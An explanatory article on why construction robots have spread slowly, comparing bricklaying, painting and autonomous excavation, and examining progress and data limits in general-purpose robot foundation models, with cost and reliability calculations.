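After an engineer seals the drawings, people still dig the foundations, lay the bricks and paint the walls. Inventors have tried to mechanise bricklaying since at least 1899, and newer companies have built robots for painting, drilling, excavation and many other jobs. Nearly all of these machines do only one task. A few excavators now dig with nobody in the cab, and Singapore's government requires robots on some of its building projects, but bricklaying robots are still rare.

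### Why building sites are hard for machines

In a car factory, a conveyor brings each car to the robot, which makes the same weld in the same place thousands of times. On a building site, a robot has to travel to the work, and its surroundings change as the building goes up. A corridor that was clear on Monday may be full of plasterboard on Tuesday. The next project will probably have a different floor plan, ground and contractors.

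Materials vary too. Monumental, a Dutch company that makes bricklaying robots, trained its vision software on red and light-coloured bricks. Its founder, Salar al Khafaji, says in *What bricklaying has taught Monumental about robots in construction* (Wessling, 2026) that the company learned a couple of weeks before one early job that the bricks would be pitch black. The software couldn't recognise them, although the change would have made little difference to a human bricklayer, and the company had to retrain it. Engineers call this a problem of transfer, meaning a system's ability to handle objects or places that were not in its training.

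A dozen subcontractors may share a site, and each depends on the others. Al Khafaji points out that a robot can't lay bricks until someone delivers them. When bricks are late, human bricklayers can spend the day on another job, but a machine that only lays bricks earns nothing. *Where are the robotic bricklayers* (Potter, 2021) describes a project on which the masons changed the brick size, so the robot's operators had to redo its digital map of where each brick went. On another job, the robot's platform was too heavy for the bracing on the wall, which slowed the whole project.

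The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found that output per worker in US construction was lower in 2020 than in 1970, although it had risen greatly in the economy as a whole. Some of the decline could be measurement error, because statisticians have to separate higher prices from better buildings. If a new house costs 30% more because it has better insulation, and statisticians treat the whole increase as inflation, the builders appear to have produced nothing extra. Goolsbee and Syverson also counted homes built per worker, which needs no adjustment for prices, and that measure did not improve much either. This count also misses better insulation, so the true record may be somewhat less bad. Few people in the industry dispute that it is weak. Potter, who writes the blog Construction Physics, discusses why building gets neither cheaper nor faster in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode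 *Brian Potter*.

### What a bricklayer does

A bricklayer spreads mortar, presses a brick into it and taps the brick until it lines up with a string stretched along the wall. They then scrape off the mortar that squeezes out and, before the rest sets, shape the joint so that it sheds rain. Mortar is a mixture of sand, cement and water that behaves partly like a liquid and partly like a solid. Workers mix it on site, so each batch differs a little, and bricklayers rely on tacit knowledge to adjust.

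Potter compares laying bricks with driving nails. A nail gun applies about the same force each time, and a nail that goes in slightly crooked still holds. But if one brick sits too high, the bricks above it will too, so someone has to keep measuring the wall and correcting it. A carpenter using a nail gun also chooses where each nail goes, while a bricklaying machine has to find the right place for each brick itself.

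Corners and openings interrupt the repetition of bricklaying. Where two walls meet, the bricks usually overlap in alternate layers to tie the walls together. Around a window, the bricklayer cuts bricks to fit and then builds over a lintel, the beam that carries the wall above. American block walls also contain a lot of steel reinforcement, which somebody has to place as the wall rises.

### Bricklaying machines from 1899 to SAM100

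The earliest bricklaying machines, patented in 1899, 1904 and 1924, were meant to run along the top of a wall, lay a strip of mortar and set down bricks at regular intervals. They couldn't measure where a brick had landed. A 1967 machine called the Motor Mason worked similarly. From the late 1980s researchers tried robot arms with sensors, but many avoided mortar by designing walls that didn't need it. Pritschow, one of these researchers, wrote in 1996 that handling mortar was too difficult a problem to solve.

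The American company Construction Robotics built SAM (the commercial version is the SAM100), a robot that lays ordinary bricks with mortar and leaves the hardest parts of the work to people. It was laying bricks on a site in Victor, New York, in October 2013, according to NSPE's *Robot Masons Headed for Job Sites in 2015* (2014). SAM is an arm on a wheeled base, with a conveyor for bricks and a mortar dispenser. It picks up a brick, coats it with mortar and places it according to a digital map, while sensors compensate for the movement of the platform.

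At its best, SAM lays bricks about five times as fast as a person. It can't turn corners or finish joints, so masons lay the ends of each wall, clean up the mortar and occasionally tap a brick level. A technician also has to stay on site. Potter found that SAM did well on long walls but struggled to beat human masons on short ones.

Suppose bricklayers take 12 hours to build a long wall and 4.5 hours to build one a quarter of its length. A robot lays the straight runs five times as fast while a technician watches, but it needs two hours of setup at each wall.

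| Hours of human labour | Long wall, no robot | Long wall, robot | Short wall, no robot | Short wall, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laying straight runs | 8 | 1.6 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Ends and openings | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Finishing joints | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Setting up the robot | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 7.6 | 4.5 | 4.9 |

The robot cuts labour by 37% on the long wall but slightly increases it on the short one. Doubling its speed would hardly help on the short wall, where it spends only 24 minutes laying bricks.

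Construction Robotics has had more success with MULE, a mechanical arm that carries the weight of a heavy block while the mason guides it into place. MULE doesn't replace anyone. Fortune (2019) reported that the International Union of Bricklayers and Allied Craftworkers had welcomed it more warmly than SAM, which some masons feared would replace them. In 2019 the company's robots cost between $75,000 and $500,000.

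### Hadrian X and the speed of laying blocks

The Hadrian X, made by the Australian company FBR, uses adhesive instead of mortar. It is a truck with a long hollow boom that carries building blocks to its tip, where a robot arm applies the adhesive and places each block. The boom sways, so the system measures the movement and corrects for it in real time. The boom's reach also lets the machine work in corners and tight hallways, where SAM could not. But the builder has to use a wall system that suits the machine. The Robot Report describes one that combines special blocks and adhesive with an outer coating such as acrylic render. On the early projects, workers still had to install the reinforcement by hand.

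FBR announced in 2020 that a sustained rate of more than 200 blocks an hour would make the machine commercially competitive in most markets, according to The Construction Index's *Block-laying robot achieves commercial laying speed* (2020). It has since published these rates, although the blocks were not all the same size:

| Year | Blocks an hour | What the machine was building |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 174 on average, 228 in the best hour | A small commercial and community centre in Byford, Western Australia |
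| 2023 | More than 240 on average | A test structure of American blocks, outdoors |
| 2024 | 330 | A test structure of 751 American blocks |
| 2025 | More than 285 | A test of the newest machine |

FBR's machine did its first commercial job at the Byford centre, and The Market Online reports that it built the walls in a week, through hail and heavy rain. The faster rates come from short tests. A structure of 751 blocks takes just over two hours at 330 blocks an hour, and the newest machine built its test walls in one hour and 21 minutes. In 2022 FBR designed the machine to lay up to 500 blocks an hour, and Potter reports that the company had earlier aimed for 1,000.

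FBR passed its own threshold in tests but still did not attract customers. Its revenue for the year to June 2026 was A$551,558, none of it from laying blocks. FBR's *Appendix 4D Half year report* (2026) attributes A$528,661 to sales of trucks that the company had kept in stock for the American market, and A$22,897 to a development contract with the shipbuilder Samsung Heavy Industries. FBR's *Appendix 4E & Unaudited Preliminary Financial Report* (2026) discloses that the company had A$27,814 in cash at the end of June and expected its auditor to question whether it could stay in business.

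Price may be one obstacle to wider use of the Hadrian bricklaying robot. A builder in New South Wales signed a non-binding agreement that put the cost of one machine at A$7.8 million. If the machine lasts ten years and a bricklayer costs A$120,000 a year, the purchase price equals the pay of 6.5 bricklayers over that time. Potter estimates that an American mason sets about 400 blocks a day, so 6.5 masons would set 2,600. To match them, Hadrian would have to work at its test speed of 285 blocks an hour for about nine hours every working day, and the builder would still have to pay for its crew, repairs and transport between sites. The comparison is rough because the blocks differ, but a machine that sits idle for half the week has little chance of paying for itself.

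The machine also needs permission to drive. The one FBR sent to the United States had only a temporary exemption from federal emissions and vehicle-safety rules. In April 2026, shortly before the exemption was due to expire, FBR (2026) announced that the machine was returning to Australia.

FBR now also uses its boom technology for welding. An American equipment dealer has placed a conditional order worth A$990,000 for its first welding robot, which will help to build barges. Another planned machine would replace the heat-resistant bricks lining the vessels that carry molten metal in steelworks. This work is also bricklaying, but a steelworks needs it often and in the same place. FBR expects to spend several years developing this machine.

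Monumental's approach is closer to SAM's, but with smaller machines. One robot places bricks with one arm and applies mortar with the other, while two other robots keep it supplied. Monumental works as a bricklaying subcontractor and doesn't sell its robots, so the builder doesn't need to buy a machine or find work for it. Al Khafaji told Wessling that only about a tenth of the technology is specific to bricklaying, and the rest is for operating robots on a site. If that's right, a second trade should cost much less to automate than the first. But he also says construction robotics in general is at the stage of small pilots.

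### Painting robots in Singapore

Foreigners hold nearly four-fifths of construction jobs in Singapore, and contractors find them increasingly hard to recruit. The government has responded by subsidising and sometimes requiring robots. By July 2026 contractors had used more than 25 types of robot on about 60 projects, up from almost none in 2022, according to *Turning to robots amid S’pore’s construction labour crunch* (Ng, 2026). Those were only about 5% of the larger projects. At an industry event the same month, officials gave slightly higher figures of roughly 30 products and 70 projects.

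Painting robots are among the most common. A contractor or the robot's supplier loads a digital model of the room, and the robot then sprays the walls and ceilings by itself. Novabuild, a supplier that has finished more than 160,000 square metres across 25 projects in Singapore, still relies on people for the edges, corners and places where painted areas overlap, according to one of its managers in JTC's *Transforming Construction Sites in Singapore with Automation*. One tiling robot lays a tile in a minute and a half, compared with four or five minutes by hand, but workers tile the edges of the room, where the tiles differ in size, according to Liew's *Robots painting and laying tiles revolutionize construction in Singapore*.

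Edmund Ng, founder of the painting subcontractor Seng Soon Huat, says one worker with three robots can do what used to take six workers. The Building and Construction Authority (BCA), the regulator, estimates that a painting robot replaces up to 80% of manual work. If people still do at least a fifth of the work by hand, output per worker can rise at most fivefold, however fast the robots are, so the two figures can't both be right for the same job. Ng's figure probably covers only the large open walls.

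Even so, it provides a starting point for working out whether the robots pay. They cost between S$80,000 and S$180,000 each. Suppose a foreign painter costs the contractor S$30,000 a year, including the government's levy on foreign workers, housing and transport. Three robots that save five painters would then save S$150,000 a year, if there were enough painting to keep them busy. The payback period, the time a purchase takes to earn back its price, is

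payback in years = price ÷ yearly saving

| | Cheapest robots | Dearest robots |
|---|---|---|
| Price of three | S$240,000 | S$540,000 |
| Yearly saving if always busy | S$150,000 | S$150,000 |
| Payback if always busy | 1.6 years | 3.6 years |
| Yearly saving if payback takes 6.5 years | S$37,000 | S$83,000 |

The last row is based on users' data. *Robotics & automation in Spore* (Southeast Asia Construction, 2026) reports that BCA used such data to estimate a payback period of six to seven years for a painting robot without a subsidy. On these assumptions, the robots save between a quarter and just over half of what they would save if they were always busy and always replaced five people. Repairs and touching up explain some of the difference. So does idle time, because many contractors don't have a continuous supply of one task, according to Keefe Wayne Teo, whose company makes grouting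 robots.

A subsidy of 50 to 70% cuts the payback period for a painting robot to two or three years. Robots that level wet concrete work up to four times as fast as people, and a subsidised firm recovers their cost within about six months. Without the subsidy, that would take only about a year, so these robots may already be worth buying.

Since late 2025 the industrial developer JTC, a government agency, has required robots in its construction tenders. The Housing and Development Board (HDB), which builds most of the country's homes, will use them on 16 of the 31 public housing projects it has tendered since 2025. The number of projects with robots therefore partly reflects policy. It shows that contractors can finish buildings with robots, but not that they would have bought them otherwise. Andy Lu, who runs a construction company, told Ng that firms hesitate to spend S$100,000 on a robot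 that may not work. Another contractor, quoted in a JTC account of the same event, found it easy to buy a robot but harder to keep people using it.

In September 2026 BCA announced a scheme that pays up to half the cost of robots that suppliers lease to contractors. To qualify, a supplier must have at least five robots and a local maintenance team, and fix its rates for up to two years, according to Southeast Asia Construction's *Singapore launches robot leasing scheme and whole-of-government virtual inspection* (2026). Leasing should reduce idle time, since a robot that finishes one contractor's walls can move to another's.

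Singapore has also changed its safety rules. Automated lifts for workers and materials can run without an operator, but the law required one to stay inside, which removed most of the saving. The national development minister announced in *Speech by Minister Chee Hong Tat at Construction Tech* (Chee, 2026) that regulators had waived the requirement for a first group of projects, with door locks and other safeguards. He also said that one company's robots for skimming, which means applying a thin layer of plaster to smooth a wall, raise productivity by up to 30%, a more modest figure than most suppliers give.

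Robots also finish drywall, the plasterboard used for most interior walls in North America. The American company Canvas built one that sprays and sands the compound covering the joints between boards. The equipment maker Oshkosh bought Canvas's core technology at the start of 2026. BuiltWorlds' *2026 Robotics Top 50* (2026) lists a competing machine, Okibo's EG7, as finishing 1,000 square feet an hour and more than a million square feet in total. At that speed, one machine would finish a million square feet in about 1,000 working hours, or six months.

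Robots that mark out floors have done far more work. Before building interior walls, workers copy the plan onto the concrete with chalk lines. Dusty Robotics makes a small wheeled printer that does this at 10,000 to 15,000 square feet a day, and BuiltWorlds reports that contractors have used it on over 91 million square feet, which comes to more than 6,000 days of printing. The machine is light, runs on a flat floor, and doesn't have to push, lift or smooth anything. *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* (Thibault, 2026) similarly finds that small machines with one repetitive task have had the most success so far, although larger ones are starting to catch up.

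### Excavators without operators

Excavator operators take five years or more to become fully skilled, and contractors struggle to find enough of them. Several companies now sell or rent kits that let an existing excavator dig by itself. Bedrock Robotics, an American company led by former staff of the driverless-car firm Waymo, makes one of these kits. It has eight cameras, lidar (which measures distances with laser light), satellite positioning, motion sensors and a computer in the cab that processes the data, according to Equipment World's *Bedrock Robotics Deploys Industry's Largest Supervised Autonomous Excavator Test*.

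The site manager sets the initial plan, such as the area and depth to dig. Software trained on tens of thousands of hours of fieldwork then locates the ground, vehicles and people around the excavator, and plans and carries out the arm's movements. It also checks whether the digging is progressing and contacts a person if the excavator gets stuck.

Reports of "autonomous" excavators mix together three arrangements. In the first, an operator sits in the cab and can take over. In the second, the cab is empty but someone drives the machine remotely. In the third, the machine digs by itself with nobody on board.

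| Company | What it does on real sites | Who is in control |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, supervised test | Moved more than 65,000 cubic yards of earth at a factory site in Phoenix, Arizona, loading trucks with human drivers | The software, under human supervision |
| Bedrock, since August 2026 | Digs on sites in Texas and Nevada with an empty cab | The software, with a person to call when it gets stuck |
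| Built Robotics | Rents kits for digging trenches and driving piles, mostly for solar farms | The software |
| Gravis Robotics | Develops a kit that adds autonomous digging to existing excavators | The software, with little work yet outside development |
| Caterpillar | Sells a system, common in mines and on large civil projects, that lets one person oversee several machines | A remote operator, with some automatic functions |

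Bedrock removed the operators after a year of supervised work. Its first sites with empty cabs include a water treatment plant in Nevada and a 1.2 million cubic yard earthmoving job with Zachry Construction. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Peterson, told Oitzman (2026), in *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off*, that the machines clear earth and make rough cuts for foundations, and that the company is only beginning to attempt finer work. The kit takes less than a day to install, but in August Bedrock still used only new excavators that it had fitted and tested at its headquarters, because it depends on every sensor in the machine working properly. Peterson expected the kit to run on contractors' own machines by the end of the year.

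Built Robotics has a longer but narrower record. Sacra's *Bedrock main rival to Gravis* repeats the company's claim of more than 20,000 autonomous hours, mainly from solar farms, where a crew may drive thousands of identical steel posts into open ground. Its machines handle much less variety than Bedrock's. Gravis raised $200 million in August 2026, but Mugglehead describes its work as mostly development, without widespread use on live sites. In Singapore, JTC and the Japanese builder Kajima began testing heavy equipment with nobody at the controls, the country's first such trial, according to AsiaOne's *Look, no operator* (2026).

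Bedrock claims that its excavators are approaching human productivity, according to The Rundown's *Bedrock’s autonomous excavators target construction’s operator shortage*. They may not need to reach it, because a machine that digs 80% as fast as an operator but works 16 hours a day instead of eight moves 60% more earth, provided that trucks are there to take it away.

How often the machines call for help matters at least as much. If each excavator needs five minutes of a person's attention every hour, one person could look after at most 12, and fewer in practice because some calls would overlap. If each needs 30 minutes, one person can look after only two, and the saving in labour falls from about 90% to 50%. The cabs are empty in both cases, so a record of calls per shift from Bedrock's sites would be better evidence of automation than the absence of a driver.

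### Why digging has gone further than bricklaying

Mistakes in rough excavation are easy to fix. If the bucket leaves a bump, the next pass removes it, and a satellite or laser survey can confirm that the ground matches the plan. Bricklaying errors accumulate up the wall, and a bricklayer can correct a brick only until the mortar sets. Painting mistakes fall somewhere in between, because a missed patch shows at once and a second coat usually fixes it.

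| | Bricklaying | Painting | Rough digging |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes it hard | Mortar varies, and each brick affects those above it | Corners, edges and furniture or materials in the way | People, vehicles and buried pipes nearby |
| What people still do | Corners, joints and steel reinforcement, depending on the machine | Edges, corners and touching up | Planning, fine digging and rescuing stuck machines |
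| What the robot replaces | A trowel and a bricklayer | A roller or sprayer and a painter | The operator of a machine the contractor already has |
| Use in 2026 | Small pilots | Regular use in Singapore, with subsidies | First sites with nobody in the cab |

The third row may matter most. Excavators replaced gangs of workers with shovels generations ago, so a contractor who wants to automate digging already has the expensive machine and only has to add sensors and software. Bricklayers use inexpensive tools, so a builder who wants to automate bricklaying has to pay for the machine as well as its software. Hadrian's price includes a truck, a boom and a block-handling system.

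Digging is more dangerous to automate than painting, though, because an excavator that cuts a gas pipe or hits a worker can kill someone. If an excavator makes 1,000 scoops in a shift, with a one-in-a-million chance of a serious accident on each, it would have an accident about once in 1,000 shifts, or every four years. A fleet of 1,000 would have about one every working day. Autonomous excavators therefore need to become much more reliable as they become more common. Contractors can reduce the danger by keeping people out of the digging area, but that is harder once the other trades arrive.

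Some of this could change if one robot could do several trades, as the makers of humanoid robots hope, because it would be idle less often than a robot that needs a steady supply of one task.

### Moving the work into a factory

Builders can also avoid many of these difficulties by making parts of the building in a factory, where the floor stays level, rain doesn't reach the materials, and the part comes to the robot. Singapore has adopted this method, called prefabrication, much faster than it has adopted robots on site. According to Chee, new developments that use digital project systems and prefabrication accounted for about 20% of floor area in 2018 and about 70% in 2025. These figures overstate the share of the work done in factories, because a building counts even if workers do much of it on site.

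Factories can make some of the parts that are hard for robots to build on site. The American company Toggle assembles cages of steel reinforcement with industrial robots and delivers them to the site, and the Swedish firm Randek has built machinery for prefabricated timber buildings since the 1940s. BotBuilt, also American, uses AI to adjust to the twists and knots in timber, which caused problems for older machines. Bricklaying is also easier for robots indoors. Potter found only one machine from the robot-arm research of the 1980s and 1990s that may have been used in production, a German one that assembled wall panels in a factory-like setting with human help.

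Factories have a different problem, unsteady demand. A factory with fixed costs of $10 million a year adds $20,000 to the cost of each home if it makes 500 of them, and $50,000 if a slump cuts output to 200. A builder who uses subcontractors can hire fewer of them when demand falls. Finished parts also have to fit on a truck, and each site still needs its own foundations and connections to water and power. Factories work best when buildings are alike, which many buyers and planners resist.

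HDB is better placed to deal with this than most builders because it orders very large numbers of similar flats, while few private builders control enough housing to redesign it for robots. According to CNA's *HDB scales up robotics and automation solutions to increase construction productivity* (2026), HDB is standardising its precast concrete parts further and has a group working on guidelines for designing buildings that robots can work in more easily. If robots can reach the corners of a room, workers have less to paint by hand, and standardising rooms reduces the number of new digital models needed.

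Faster machines may not shorten a project much. In *Rapid Construction Techniques*, Vernon describes a competition in which workers built an ordinary American house on site in under three hours, with no prefabricated parts, after a team had spent months planning it. Most builders don't plan in that detail because it costs more than the time saved is worth, so a normal house spends many days waiting for the next trade, an inspection or a delivery.

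Bricklaying would also take up only a small part of the building time in FBR's plans. The company designed its Hadrian robot to lay all the walls of a standard double-brick house in one day, and hopes to use it in a business that would finish a whole home, from groundwork to completion, in just under 100 days.

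## General-purpose robots and the skilled trades

A robot that could do several trades could take on repairs, which vary too much for anyone to build a separate machine for each. One such repair is replacing a leaking pipe in an old house, which plumbers do every day and robots are still far from being able to do.

The job might start with a brown stain on a kitchen ceiling, below a bathroom. It demands several things of the plumber:

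- Diagnosis: a stain that grows only after someone showers suggests a drain or a failed seal, while one that grows all day suggests a supply pipe, which is always under pressure. Water also runs along the joists, so the hole may be two metres from the stain.
- Reach: the pipe runs between joists, and the plumber may have to work by touch, with one hand.
- Force control: a joint has to be tight enough to seal, but too much force cracks an eighty-year-old fitting.
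- Improvisation: the stop valve has seized, or the pipe turns out to be steel in a size that shops no longer sell.
- Care: an open supply pipe can release more than ten litres a minute, so one mistake with the water on can ruin the kitchen.

Apprentice plumbers have to learn how to diagnose faults and make joints, but they can already reach behind a pipe and feel for a nut, perhaps because evolution had so long to refine human hands. Robot makers find this dexterity the hardest part of the job to reproduce.

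### How a robot learns a task

Most companies trying to build general-purpose robots now use a robot foundation model, a large model that learns from varied physical data and that developers then adapt to particular robots and tasks. The general stage, pretraining, uses recordings of people or robots at work that include the camera's view and the hands' movements at each moment. The model predicts the next movements from a stretch of recording, and the training program adjusts the model slightly to reduce the difference between its prediction and what the hands did. Pretraining consists of an enormous number of these adjustments, called gradient steps.

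Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on recordings of one task. An operator often makes these recordings by steering the robot remotely, a method called teleoperation. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), from Physical Intelligence, an American company that makes these models, describes a routine in which a team collects demonstrations, trains the model, tests it on the robot, and uses the failures to decide what to record next. If a plumbing robot cut copper pipe cleanly but crushed plastic pipe, the team would record more demonstrations of cutting plastic.

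Companies disagree about what the general stage should contain. *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), reports that Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind start from models that can already process pictures and text, 1X starts from a video generator, and Skild AI relies on huge numbers of simulated robots. Generalist, another American company, starts with recordings of physical work. All of them are betting that broad training works better than training from scratch on each task, and there is decent evidence for this. The Toyota Research Institute compared a fine-tuned general model with single-task specialists in 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones, and the general model did as well as or better than the specialists on nearly every task.

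### Epoch AI's ratings by task

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain rated robots on particular tasks, using the best robot for each task. They counted only robots that work without a person controlling them.

| Task | Rating | What robots had done |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research stage | Positioned planks while a person drove the screws |
| Connect cables inside a PC case | Significant limits in lab | Plugged cables into ports that were easy to reach |
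| Insert keys, cards and other small objects | Significant limits in lab | Turned a key, about five times slower than a person |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | Succeeded on 95% of T-shirts and shorts and 75% of harder items such as jeans |
| Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | Worked for an hour at about 95% accuracy and a quarter of human speed |
| Pick and place varied warehouse items | Production deployment | Worked in real warehouses at more than 99% reliability |

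The cable task is the closest to the leaking pipe, because the robot has to work in a cramped space that it can't see into properly. Robots had done well on easier versions, but none had attempted the work inside a case. One research system inserted four kinds of rigid connector without a failure, though it took 27 seconds for each. The Chinese battery maker CATL claimed 99% reliability at human speed for humanoid robots that plug flexible cables into battery packs.

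Rivière and Denain conclude that the main bottleneck is transfer, meaning a robot's ability to apply what it has learned to new tasks and settings. Most demonstrations show a robot that has trained on one task in one setting, and Rivière and Denain advise assuming that it can't do anything else unless the developer shows otherwise. A warehouse owner can work around this limit by arranging the building to suit the robot, but a robot repairing old houses would have to adapt to unfamiliar conditions on every job.

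They worry less about speed. Robots typically take three to ten times as long as a person, but they can work 20 hours a day, and a household may not mind if the laundry takes all afternoon. Slowness matters more in plumbing, where a two-hour repair would take 6 to 20 hours with the water off.

### What the newer models can do

Generalist released its GEN-1 model in April 2026. Robots running it averaged 99% success on tasks where the company's previous model, GEN-0, averaged 64% and a model with no pretraining averaged 19%. Each task needed only about an hour of robot data. One robot packed phones 100 times in a row without help, and another packed blocks 1,800 times.

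After an unbroken run of n successes, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. That means less than 0.2% for the blocks and less than 3% for the phones, assuming the company didn't pick its best run. GEN-1 takes 15.5 seconds to pack a phone, or about 1,860 in an eight-hour shift. At a 1% failure rate, a person would have to sort out about 19 phones per shift, which a factory could easily accept.

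In these tests, the robot stayed at a workstation and worked with the same products. Generalist also acknowledges that some tasks it tried fell short of 99%. The hour of data needed per task is manageable, since a company could record an hour for each of 300 common pipe fittings in a couple of months. The robot would still have trouble with fittings nobody thought to record.

GEN-1.5, which followed in August, addresses that problem. According to Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, a person can put a single 3- to 12-second demonstration in the model's 30-second memory, and the robot then attempts the task with no further training. It averaged 59% success across ten tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of a wallet. After ten gradient steps on five minutes of recordings, the average rose to 83%.

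If this keeps improving, a robot might not need to know every fitting beforehand. A plumber could show it the movement on the spot, or from an office, since GEN-1.5 can also copy some demonstrations recorded in a simulator. For now the tasks are very short, and Generalist describes skills learned from one demonstration as more brittle than fine-tuned ones. A repair made of 30 such movements, each succeeding 83% of the time, would be completed without an error about 0.4% of the time. According to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026), Skild AI has since announced a model that copies tasks of up to ten minutes from one video.

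GEN-1.5 also improvises. After training on sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, it swept with a banana, and when it had a dustpan, it used that to lift the block and tip it into the bowl. It sometimes sorted blocks by colour without having been shown how. Plumbing needs this kind of resourcefulness, but Generalist itself warned in April that unplanned behaviour can be a liability. For example, a robot that also tightened the neighbouring joint could crack it.

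In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 challenges for humanoid robots, such as opening doors, peeling an orange and using a key, and Physical Intelligence demonstrated ten of them within three and a half months. But according to Understanding AI, the robots succeeded only 52% of the time and took four to ten times as long as a person on most tasks. Training a robot to turn a sock inside out took 176 recorded examples, about eight hours of data. Holson issued a harder list in January 2026, including hammering a nail, and Understanding AI knew of no announced solution by September.

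In October, Physical Intelligence released a service that lets other firms fine-tune its latest models on their own robots. After four days of work with the service, one customer, Almond, had the two-armed robot it builds smoothing the rough edges of parts that go into that robot. Another, Actor, runs a wheel loader on a commercial job in Utah with nobody on board. Videos of these machines can't show how often they need help. Physical Intelligence calls real applications "not easy" and thinks that a construction application takes an entire company. At the end of October it was negotiating a valuation of about $20 billion but had no revenue yet (Dina 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*).

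### Thirty unfamiliar homes

The most direct test of transfer so far came from Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, in September 2026. The company rented 30 homes around San Francisco and sent in robots running its new model, Helix 2.5, without collecting any data there first. The robots had to put away toys, make beds and fold towels among unfamiliar furniture and objects. They completed 56% of the trials. A trial failed if the robot left any part of the chore unfinished, ran out of time or needed a person to step in for safety. The Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 gives the fullest breakdown in *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026).

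| Chore | Trials completed | Success | Implied success per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a bed | 94 of 140 | 67% | |
| Fold four towels and put them in a basket | 87 of 140 | 62% | 89% per towel |
| Put 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 56 of 140 | 40% | 94% per toy |

The last column is calculated for 14 toys, assuming that mistakes are independent. On those assumptions, the robot was better at single items than the headline result suggests. But to clear the room 99% of the time, it would need to succeed with 99.93% of toys, which means cutting its failures per toy nearly ninetyfold.

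Figure had trained the robots on the three chores elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new. The robots also didn't have to decide what needed doing. And a forgotten toy and an emergency stop count as equal failures in the success rate, although failures in plumbing can range from an untidy joint to a flood.

Rivals disagreed about what the result meant. Tony Zhao, who runs Sunday Robotics, pointed out that the robot failed nearly half the time and argued that useful work takes reliability as well as generalisation. The robotics founder Nikolai Ensslen took the 44% failure rate as proof that robots trained by imitation don't generalise at all. That seems too harsh. An identical model without the pretraining succeeded in only about 9% of trials, so some of what Figure's model learned in pretraining did carry over to unfamiliar homes. Zhao's objection is stronger, because a household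 needs a robot it can trust to handle dishes unsupervised.

Success rates depend so heavily on the choice of task that comparing them across companies is nearly meaningless. In April, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reported that robots fail about 88% of household tasks, according to Stanford's AI Index. Generalist announced a 99% success rate the same month.

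### Planning the whole repair

The pipe repair also needs a plan that changes as the plumber opens up the ceiling. According to Understanding AI, today's best robot demonstrations involve tasks that take a person several minutes at most. Physical Intelligence's models can keep track of about 15 minutes of work by compressing what they have seen into text. Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics company Genesis AI, expects robot companies to supply skills lasting five to ten minutes and general AI companies to supply the long-range planning.

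A language model could probably already suggest the likely causes of a ceiling stain from photographs and a few questions. Directing a robot's hands is harder. Anthropic tested language models as supervisors that judged whether a robot model's proposed movements would fail. Together they usually did worse than the robot model alone, though the best supervisors came close, and the strongest models helped on tasks that the robot model couldn't do by itself. Pipe repair is one of those tasks, so supervision may help there first.

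*Understanding AI* doubts that planning can be cleanly separated from physical work. A plumber who feels a steel pipe flake under the wrench can tell that the next metre is probably corroded too, and changes the plan. If the planning model receives only a report that the grip failed, it may tell the robot to try again.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Robots may lag behind chatbots mainly because they have had so little data to learn from. The roboticist Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data behind a large vision-language model. The largest set of teleoperated robot data then held about one year's worth. Goldberg concluded that, at the current rate of collection, a general-purpose robot with as much data as ChatGPT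 would arrive in 100,000 years.

That rate has already changed. GEN-1 learned from half a million hours of recordings, which is about 57 years. When Generalist released GEN-0 in November 2025, it gave the dataset as about 270,000 hours, so the total grew by 85% in five months and was doubling every 5.6 months. The time to reach Goldberg's target at that pace is

time = 5.6 months × log₂(100,000 ÷ 57) = 5.6 × 10.8 ≈ 60 months

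or about five years, which would mean 2031.

Figure instead collects data by paying people to film themselves doing chores and jobs through its phone app. At launch the app received 30 minutes of video every second, according to Figure's *Introducing Index*. By October the rate was about 35 minutes, according to Fox (2026), *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*. At that rate, the app receives about 2,100 years of video a year.

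| Assumption | Time to reach 100,000 years of data |
|---|---|
| One year of data a year, as in 2025 | 100,000 years |
| Generalist adds the same number of hours every five months | About 1,600 years |
| Figure's app keeps receiving 35 minutes a second | About 48 years |
| Generalist's data keeps growing by 85% every five months | About 5 years |
| Figure's app receives 100 times as much as at launch | About 7 months |

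The last row shows Figure's ambition, if its "path to 100x" refers to the upload rate. The answers range from months to 100,000 years because they depend almost entirely on the assumed growth rate, which two data points from one company can't establish. Figure's weekly contributors roughly doubled between the launch and October, from 44,000 to more than 90,000, but the amount of video arriving each second rose by only about a sixth.

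Cost wouldn't necessarily stop the growth. A hundred thousand years is 876 million hours, about what 440,000 people could record in a year of full-time work. At $10 an hour, that would cost $8.8 billion. Figure has promised to spend more than $1 billion on data and computing over twelve months, so a few rich companies could afford it.

Nobody knows whether 100,000 years of data is the right target, so none of this is a forecast of when robots will be able to do the work. GEN-1 reached 99% on simple tasks with less than a thousandth of that amount. Learning to handle rare events in skilled trades might take far more, or a thousand well-chosen hours. Goldberg's own company, Ambi Robotics, had collected 22 years of data from parcel-sorting machines by 2025, but that did not produce a general-purpose robot. Variety matters at least as much as quantity. Figure discards videos too similar to ones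 it already has, and counts 373 different tasks and 116 different settings in every 1,000 hours.

### Can people and simulators supply the data?

The table above also mixes different kinds of data. Goldberg's one year of data came from robots and includes the exact position of every motor. Generalist's 57 years came from people wearing inexpensive devices, and Figure's videos also show people. Whether the gap is closing depends on how well recordings of people can replace data from robots.

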